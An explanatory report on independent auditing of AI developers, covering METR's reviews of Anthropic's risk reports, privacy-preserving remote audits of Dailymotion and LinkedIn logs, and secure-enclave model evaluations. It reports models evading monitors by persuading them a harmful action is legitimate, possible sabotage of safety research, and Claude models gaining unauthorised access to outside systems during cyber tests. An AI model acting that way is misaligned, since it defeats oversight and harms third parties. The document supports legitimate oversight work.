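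A right to veto can still distort what readers learn over many reviews. Suppose outside experts write ten reviews, four of them critical, and owners block three of the critical ones. Readers then see seven reviews, only one of them critical. METR's review was critical and Anthropic allowed its publication, so the veto did no damage here. But readers can't tell from a published review how many others an owner has blocked.

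Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR relies mainly on donations, has never taken funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it accepts a large number of free tokens for using their models. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. METR can therefore probably afford to turn down a contract it dislikes, but it can't buy access to a company's internal records.

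Such a review mainly takes expert time, on both sides. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes a more laborious case. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the section on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's February report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

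### What METR found

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It expects little harm from misalignment it already knows about, or from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It also thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If it is wrong about the context-dependent kind, it thinks its safeguards would be "likely" to prevent a catastrophe, but only "somewhat likely" if it is wrong about the pervasive kind.

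METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

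The last point makes METR's agreement much less reassuring. An answer of "low" is barely evidence if the method would probably give it whether the risk was low or high. The remaining evidence is METR's own view of what the models could do in July, which will need revising as models improve.

According to 春夏冬, METR's detailed objections concern the first claim and the claim about context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert capabilities to estimate whether a model could evade the systems that monitor its use inside the company. METR thought the benchmark missed important tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models have since used such tactics in real incidents. Some of these incidents also count as undiscovered, context-dependent misalignment, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely, so METR doubted the whole line of argument.

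METR became more pessimistic after reading the internal version of the report, which contained withheld examples of worrying behaviour by models and showed how the monitoring had responded. It thought that two routes by which a model could sabotage safety research were riskier than the public evidence implied, and that the monitoring was weaker. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and run a test in which people attack the monitoring system from end to end. It also wanted Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI might corrupt the company's internal decisions about safety.

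### How far a reader can trust documents chosen by the owner

METR had no technical means of checking that the examples were genuine or that Anthropic had included the worst ones. Authenticity is probably the smaller worry here, because a company has little reason to invent evidence that its own monitoring is weak. A reviewer can take such evidence more or less at face value, but reassuring evidence from the same company deserves more suspicion. Contract access without verification is therefore better for showing outsiders credible evidence of problems than for reassuring them.

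Completeness is the bigger worry, because even an honest owner may not know what it has left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The search found three incidents in which the model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

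Preparing records for an outside reviewer exposed the gap, which is a good argument for outside review. But a reviewer who had received the results of the first search in July would have had the wrong number of incidents, even though the records were authentic.

Reviewers are in a stronger position when the fault is in the owner's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different section of the February report, on the risk that AI would automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results revealed little about the overall risk because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

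METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In both May and October, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Attacking a monitoring system gives a reviewer new evidence, so it is a better way to judge the system than reading a description of it. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses. The Anthropic exercise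 covered only some of the systems, which may be why METR was still asking for an end-to-end test in October.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to 春夏冬, the team's six members get company hardware, workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

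The main exclusions are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it excludes the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak something by accident, and because the architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment. If it does matter, Anthropic can approve an exception. The contract also separates the six from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

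The owner's fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a system METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator with access to several leading developers is an attractive target, even if its staff never leak anything.

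METR's right to publish has varied as much as its access. The table compares the embedded team's terms with those of three other METR projects. METR published one of these, a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

| Project | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models with their chain of thought, and non-public evidence | Approved which non-public evidence appeared, but had no editorial control |
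| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics, conversations with researchers | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto, but can redact certain categories of information |

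Anthropic has the final say on whether something falls into a category it can redact. METR keeps the right to tell the public what access and information it had. If Anthropic redacted an important finding, readers would depend on METR to tell them that something was missing.

### When the owner redacts the evidence

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

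*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. The access was greater than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR used records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

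METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 times or three times the old one. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen, so readers can't judge whether that evidence was strong enough to favour two over, say, 1.4.

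METR's private access improved what the public knows on one point. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the figure was to two.

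In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets that rival developers could use to speed up their work. This defence has some merit, because if the worry is that AI research is already moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up could make the problem worse. But an owner could make the same argument about almost any evidence on this question, and outsiders can't tell when it is true. METR thought that readers had to rely on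 its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to this kind of reliance more generally. Cotra considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Readers know roughly what an accountant did in private because accountants can follow agreed rules, but METR is still working out its methods, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find its mistakes.

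### An evaluator that runs the model itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested one of Anthropic's models directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute set Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August. Anthropic published its analysis on 23 October, at the same time as another, independent report.

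Because the institute ran the tests, it did not have to rely on Anthropic to choose the examples. It also knew the number of runs, so it could report a rate of about 21%. A few incidents chosen by an owner can show that something happens, but not how often. But the tests themselves caused some of the harm, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. The tests also could not show whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch the same behaviour in the agents its own staff use. An evaluator needs to see inside the company to check that, and so needs the company's permission.

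### Independence and the risk of losing access

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. As for closeness, METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

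Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms for the embedded team. Those terms remove the veto, which answers part of the objection, but Anthropic still chose METR and admits it voluntarily. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside the largest banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners.

METR responds with its funding rules and its policy of disclosing any conflict of interest that it can't remove. Its record also offers some evidence that Anthropic doesn't shut evaluators out for criticizing it. METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. But in its May, October and November reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low, so they don't show how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who concluded that the risk was high and that Anthropic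 should stop using a model.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It does not meet this standard with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluation work it pays for directly. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic says that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic also eventually wants several embedded evaluators, each publishing its own analysis, which would make the choice of any one matter less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access.

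Evaluators who work from interviews also need employees who feel free to talk. Employees who aren't sure what the rules let them disclose may say less, and the evaluator would have no way to know what they left out. A contract can reduce this problem by stating in advance what staff may discuss, as Anthropic's short list of exclusions tries to do.

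## Remote questions about company logs: Dailymotion and LinkedIn

METR's reviewers had to read Anthropic's confidential records to judge them. For many questions, though, an auditor needs only a number computed from a company's records, such as how often a video site recommends violent clips. The auditor can write a program to compute the number, and the company can run it without showing anyone the records. Dailymotion and LinkedIn tried this in 2023 with PySyft, using the simplest of OpenMined's five setups.

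### How a question reaches the log

In its published tutorial, OpenMined demonstrates the procedure on a log of 100 prompts to GPT-2 and the model's replies.

1. The owner starts a server and loads two versions of the log. The real version stays private. The mock version has the same size, columns and data types, but its values are made up.
2. The auditor opens an account on the server and downloads the mock version.
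3. The auditor writes a program and tests it on the mock version. In the tutorial, the program runs a hate-speech classifier on the replies and returns toxicity scores.
4. The auditor submits the program with a short description of the project. The request covers one named dataset, so approval for one log doesn't extend to another.
5. Someone on the owner's staff reads the program, checks it against the mock data and runs it on the real log.
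6. The owner looks at the result and, if satisfied, places it on the server for the auditor to download. Otherwise the owner can ask for changes or refuse.

The owner therefore knows the answer before deciding whether to release it. In the tutorial, the owner also deposits the answer by hand, and none of the steps would reveal if the owner deposited a different number. The auditor has to trust the owner about the result as well as the data.

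The auditor keeps the program, so another researcher can submit it again a year later. That is harder with a data clean room, an older arrangement in which researchers get access for a fixed period and then everyone deletes the data and code.

### The Christchurch Call pilots

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Governments and online platforms responded with the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments that includes reviewing whether algorithms drive users towards extremist content. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced a project to let outsiders study such algorithms, with OpenMined building the tools. According to *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, the project followed discussions with several companies, which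 governments often mediated.

By the time the pilots ended in November 2023, PySyft was running at Dailymotion, a French video platform, and at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Four outside researchers, three in the US and one in the UK, submitted programs remotely. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes the data. LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. Dailymotion provided 10 million records of video recommendations, along with its own "suggestiveness score", which combined signals of violence and sexual content.

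The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's algorithms favoured suggestive videos. According to Beers and Toner, they found that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive ones. Wagh and colleagues show that the three algorithms compared behaved differently. Algorithm A, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness scores, while B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. All the recommendations of highly suggestive videos in the comparison therefore came from A, which an average over the whole site would hide.

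The finding also depends on Dailymotion's score. If the score missed some kind of violent video, the researchers would have counted those videos as harmless, and they couldn't look up the videos behind the rows to check.

They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each algorithm spread its recommendations. It is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 if a single item gets nearly all of them.

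| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 | 48% |
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 | 23% |

The two LinkedIn figures each have a margin of error of 0.02, so they don't clearly differ. The gap between the platforms is much larger, but some of it may come from differences in what the logs record rather than from the algorithms. LinkedIn's log contains only the first post of each session, and people with different contacts will often see different posts first.

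In the LinkedIn audit, technology, finance and law also accounted for a share of posts two to three times their share of US employment. Wagh and colleagues cite this as evidence that their method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases", but it may simply reflect who uses LinkedIn. To detect bias in the algorithm, a researcher would have to compare the posts it ranked first with all the posts it could have chosen.

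These results are totals per video or per industry, so they can't show whether a site draws some viewers towards extremist material over several months, which was the question that led to the Christchurch Call. To find out, a researcher would need to follow what the site recommended to each viewer and what the viewer did next.

Most of the evidence that the pilots worked comes from people close to the tool. The pilots' technical report has four authors, all of whom have an OpenMined affiliation in the later paper by Wagh and colleagues, and one of whom had co-written OpenMined's 2023 proposal. These ties matter little for the counts, but more for claims about how easy or useful the method was.

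### Costs, and what followed

OpenMined reports that Microsoft pledged $500,000 to the initiative. The initiative also had to develop software that later audits can reuse, so this figure is not the price of an audit. Wagh and colleagues do not report how much time the platforms' own staff spent, so it is hard to say what a third platform would have to pay.

The method probably lowered legal costs. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion and the researchers avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. The researchers also did not have to take on the legal liability that usually comes with access to sensitive records, for the same reason, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*.

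The 2024 technical report proposed studying more platforms, tracking how content spreads between them and adding data on real-world effects. Participants still hoped to build a global research network in later phases, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025). But by November 2026, there was little public sign of a second round of log audits.

A general shortage of money is probably not the explanation. New Zealand's Charities Register lists income of about NZ$3.7 million and spending of about NZ$2.3 million for the Christchurch Call Foundation in the year to March 2025, although donors may have earmarked some of it. In an interview in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), the foundation's Mackenzie Rice still listed platform design and algorithms among its programmes. But its newest project tests how 11 chatbots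 respond to users exploring extremist ideas or airing grievances. This requires only conversations with the chatbots, so no company has to open its logs.

OpenMined found other users for its tools. Beers and Toner mention a trial programme for researchers at Reddit and joint analyses by the national statistical agencies of the US, Canada and Italy.

### What the noise protects

Exact totals can reveal facts about one person. Suppose a researcher asks how many lawyers in a small town saw a post, and then how many saw it excluding those at one firm. If that firm has only one lawyer, the difference between the answers shows whether that lawyer saw the post. Someone reviewing the program for either question alone might see nothing wrong with it.

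LinkedIn guarded against this with differential privacy. OpenDP, the project whose software the researchers used, reports that LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget for the queries. A method $M$ of answering questions is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible answers and every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the answer would have been almost as likely without that person, so it says little about them.

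The usual method for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If each person can change the count by at most 1, the noise needs a scale of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$, so the published count falls within six of the true one about 95% of the time. Removing one person changes the probability of any given answer by at most a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$.

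The values of $\varepsilon$ for successive queries add up, so a total budget of 2 allows four such queries, which together protect privacy much less than a single query does. Someone who began with even odds that a particular person was in the data could be at most 62% sure after one answer and 88% sure after all four.

Auditors also have to plan how they spend the budget. Asking for the same count four times and averaging the answers gives a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with about 0.7 if the auditor spends the whole budget on one query. Spending budget on exploring the data makes the final answer less precise.

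This makes good mock data valuable, and LinkedIn's was sometimes misleading. Wagh and colleagues report that it was smaller and cleaner than the real data, with a bell-shaped distribution and few outliers. The real data had long tails and many outliers, which the researchers had to learn about through repeated requests. Outliers are especially hard to handle under differential privacy. To add up view counts, for example, a researcher has to cap each person's contribution, because otherwise no finite amount of noise would hide that person. A cap that looks sensible on the mock data may exclude much of the real total.

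The noise also grows if one person appears in many rows. If a user can account for up to 100 sessions, a count of sessions needs noise with a scale of 200 (a standard deviation of about 283) to protect that user at the same $\varepsilon$. Noise of that size would hardly affect a count of a million, but it would make a count of 300 useless.

Accounts differ on whether Dailymotion used differential privacy too. According to the *OpenMined* profile, it was required for all results. Wagh and colleagues report that Dailymotion instead had its data governance team approve each query by hand, but they also write that its Gini coefficients were calculated with differential privacy.

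### Searching a training dataset

The same workflow can answer questions about the text a model learned from. In a demonstration with OpenMined, EleutherAI played the owner and hosted a dataset of more than 200,000 documents. The dataset combined ordinary web text, a public collection called OpenOrca and non-public material from the UK AI Safety Institute that was rich in information about certain biological agents. The evaluator wanted to know whether the dataset contained information about three of these agents, which were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

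The evaluator's program ranked documents by TF-IDF, a standard measure that scores a document highly if the search word is common in it and rare in the rest of the collection. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
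| influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |
| subtilis | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |

The RSV search would have returned about 60 documents, of which only six or seven were relevant. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary, so in a real audit with precision this low, the auditor would depend on the owner to say which results were relevant.

A recall of 60% can be enough because the evaluator mainly wanted to know whether the dataset contained any relevant documents. If it contains ten and the search has an independent 60% chance of finding each, the search will miss all ten only about once in 10,000 attempts. But it will miss a lone document 40% of the time, and EleutherAI warns that large models can learn from only a few documents. The misses also weren't independent. Many were documents about products and reagents, so a search can miss a whole category.

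The evaluator could calculate precision and recall because the relevant documents were already known. If a search of a company's real training data returned nothing, the dataset might contain no relevant documents, or the search might have missed them. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure how well their method works before they run it remotely.

### What an owner can refuse or hide

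The design's main guarantee is that the owner's data stay on the owner's servers throughout the audit. The owner can also veto any question by leaving a dataset off the server, rejecting a program or withholding a result. It can refuse less openly by setting the privacy budget too low for useful answers.

An auditor could ask the owner to approve or refuse each program before running it on the real log, so that an embarrassing answer couldn't influence the decision. This would be hard to enforce, because the owner has the program and the data and could run it privately before deciding. The auditor could at least publish every question the owner refused, so that readers would know what the audit didn't cover.

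An automatic budget would limit the veto more effectively. PySyft can enforce a privacy budget without anyone reviewing the answers. If an owner promised in advance to answer any query within the budget, it could no longer choose which questions to answer. It also could not stop a query that exposed a trade secret, so few companies are likely to agree voluntarily. A law that could override refusals would be another solution.

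No such promise would show that the data were real or complete. EleutherAI lists checks on the owner's honesty as work still to do. An auditor can make a rough check from outside, for example by having fifty volunteers each use Dailymotion until it recommends a particular obscure video once, then asking how often the log recorded that recommendation. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a complete log should give an answer of 50, give or take about six. A much lower answer would suggest that rows were missing or that the owner had supplied only a sample, but the check would not catch an owner who had removed only the damaging rows.

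### Are privacy and intellectual property still grounds for refusal?

OpenMined claims in its profile that the pilots showed that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". The evidence for this claim is strongest for privacy, when the question concerns a large group. LinkedIn could answer questions about 70 million rows without showing anyone an individual row, and the noise made little difference to large totals.

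The claim is weaker when an auditor has to study a small group or read the text itself. EleutherAI suggests that an owner might release some documents so that the evaluator can understand why a search missed them. That would be useful, but it would expose some of the data the design is meant to protect.

Security still depends on the person who reviews the code. A malicious program could return an ordinary-looking average with a user's details encoded in its last few digits, and a tired reviewer might not notice. Automatically adding noise to the results would help.

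Intellectual property is the hardest case, because the answer to an audit question may itself be confidential. Differential privacy hides individual people, not facts about a company. The public now knows that one Dailymotion algorithm handled 77% of traffic and that two others stayed below a score of 0.5. Dailymotion evidently accepted this, but another company could reasonably consider such facts commercially sensitive, and protecting the underlying rows would not keep those facts private.

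The pilots also tested the claim only on companies that had agreed to take part, and LinkedIn's parent was one of the project's backers. Beers and Toner make the more defensible claim that owners can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses". A company that refuses to answer a question about its logs should have to explain what the answer would reveal, not just say that the logs are confidential.

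## A shared secure enclave: the trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined

At Dailymotion and LinkedIn, only the platforms had data to protect, but the researcher with secret biology questions needs protection too. In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined tried a design for cases where both sides have secrets. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied a test, and a secure enclave ran the test on the model without showing either side the other's input. The model and the test were public stand-ins for secret ones, so the trial mainly checked whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement.

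### How two parties can share an enclave

*Double Blind Evals* explains the idea with the millionaires' problem, a puzzle from cryptography. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other their wealth. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that takes each millionaire's wealth as input, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each millionaire checks that the enclave is running this program before sending in their wealth.

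Before sending anything, each party needs to know that the machine's operator can't read the enclave's memory. The chip creates a new key whenever an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An operator who copied the memory or the disk should therefore get only encrypted data.

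Each millionaire also needs to know which program is running, and attestation provides the evidence. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip signs a report containing fingerprints of the software. Each layer of software, from the firmware through the operating system to the audit program, takes the fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. One way to record the whole chain is a running fingerprint:

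$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, L_i)$$

Here $L_i$ is the code of layer $i$, $H$ is the function that computes fingerprints, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Changing a single line in any layer changes that layer's fingerprint and all the later ones.

An operator might still replay a report made before it changed the software. Each party therefore sends the enclave a fresh random number and accepts only a report that contains that number. The operator might also show a genuine report and then route the data to a different machine. To prevent this, the enclave creates another pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in the signed report. Only the software described in the report can read data encrypted with that key.

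A fingerprint shows that the software has not changed, but not what it does. To check that, the parties also need the source code and a build process that always turns the same source into an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and check that the fingerprint matches. A party without the staff to do this can rely on someone else's rebuild, and one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a swap. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed source, so the parties have to trust the chip maker for those.

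Attestation doesn't help if the approved software is unsafe. For example, an administrator who can log in remotely can change the program after the chip has signed the report. Operating systems for enclaves therefore leave out remote login and support for a keyboard and screen. The audit program must also not send data anywhere the parties haven't agreed to. Checking this requires reading the code, so both parties approve it before the enclave receives any secrets.

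### The 2024 trial

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from the CAMEL biology dataset, a public collection of questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Five questions reveal almost nothing about a model, but the aim was to test the procedure.

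Each organisation ran its own PySyft server on a small cluster of ordinary machines. The enclave ran on a separate machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and an AMD processor that used SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for isolating and encrypting virtual machines. The H100 was the first graphics processor to support this kind of protection. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed as soon as the model started running.

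A researcher wrote the evaluation using mock versions of the model and dataset, as in the log audits. They then submitted the code with policies setting out how the enclave could use each side's assets, when it could run the code and who would get the output. Staff at both organisations separately reviewed the code and policies, and could check the attestation themselves, before signing their approval. A shared log recorded every action.

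The two servers then sent the real model and the real questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher who had started the job, deleted what remained, and shut down. The organisations also had to open their firewalls to each other's traffic, which a company's security team may find harder to accept than the cryptography.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time writing, reading and approving the evaluation. Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. That doesn't strictly contradict the trial's own figures, which are more precise and include the approval steps.

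A real audit would probably take much longer to approve. In the trial, the code was simple, nothing was at stake, and everyone who had to approve it was on the call. Trask and colleagues list the time each organisation needed to get internal permission among their measures of success, but give no figure for it. Getting that permission could easily be the longest step for a company deciding whether to load its best model into an enclave.

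Approval time depends on the program, not the number of questions. Reviewing a program with five questions takes about as long as reviewing one with 50,000, so a large benchmark needs very little approval time per question. Approval takes up more time when an auditor keeps changing the method. Twenty revisions, each needing as much discussion as the one in the trial, would take about nine hours of both organisations' time. The auditor could avoid some of this by submitting a program that selects each new prompt based on the model's last reply, since the owner would only have to approve the program once.

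Computing overhead was a minor issue. Trask and colleagues cite a performance loss of less than 5%, though this figure comes from earlier work, not from the trial. They blame the 71-second wait on immature software that more engineering could speed up. Participants had more trouble with the amount of technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without people having to read the certificates.

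### What each side could see, and the problem of scale

Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its dataset. Such code can reveal the instructions wrapped around each question and the scoring rule, which auditors often want to keep secret too. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture but not its weights. This did no harm because the model was GPT-2, whose architecture is public, but Anthropic would be unlikely to accept it for a commercial model.

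Beers and Toner conclude that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce shared control over an evaluation. The trial supports this, because each organisation could have blocked the computation and the enclave ran only what both had approved. The trial is weaker evidence that they would agree if one of them had a reason to refuse, since neither did. It also didn't show that the model in the enclave was one that customers use.

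The trial also left open whether the design would work for the largest models. Just storing the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, takes a terabyte of memory, or at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Beers and Toner think the basic research is done and that scaling up will take significant engineering work. The more cautious view of Trask and colleagues seems better founded. They warned that a cluster of enclaves could leak information about a model through the timing of messages between its processors, and that this still needed research.

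### The 2026 pilot with real secrets

OpenMined says the 2024 trial produced useful feedback but missed the central goal, which was for two organisations to protect assets that were actually confidential. Isaac and colleagues announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind and its partners had achieved this goal with a Gemini Flash Lite model.

One partner was AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing advanced AI. It used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies, and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful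 in Singapore.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot with AVERI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Test | Five public biology questions | Unreleased AILuminate prompts |
| Processors | AMD with SEV-SNP, Nvidia H100 | Intel with TDX (Intel's equivalent), Nvidia H100 |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Attestation service | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
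| Owner's code | Open to the evaluator | Partly closed to the evaluator |

Because the pilot used real secrets, it is much better evidence that organisations will accept the design. In some respects, though, AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary components, and the team judged that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the restrictions meant to stop hidden code from sending data out did not cover all of it. Google told AVERI about these gaps, and AVERI accepted them.

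Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint, because each build requires private signing keys. Its source is open, and Google publishes the expected fingerprints. Google's own services then signed and verified the attestation report. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges these limits and leaves them for future work.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied code that AVERI couldn't read and checked the attestation. In 2024 the cloud and the attestation services belonged to companies other than the model's supplier. The pilot probably protected well against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log that engineers later use for training. It protected less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the prompts, although nothing suggests that Google made one.

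Google took comparatively little risk with its secrets, because the weights never left its infrastructure. An owner that loaded its weights into an enclave on a rival's cloud would show more trust in the technology.

*Double Blind Evals* gives no scores for Gemini, so it shows that the evaluation was possible but not how safe the model is. It reports that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, as in the 2024 trial. The pilot ran on a single H100, so it did not show whether the design works for models that need many processors. The participants propose running evaluations on clusters of enclaves next. The paper also reports that MLCommons has used Google's enclaves to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models, which suggests that hospitals may find the same arrangement useful.

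### Trust in the chip maker, the attestation service and the host

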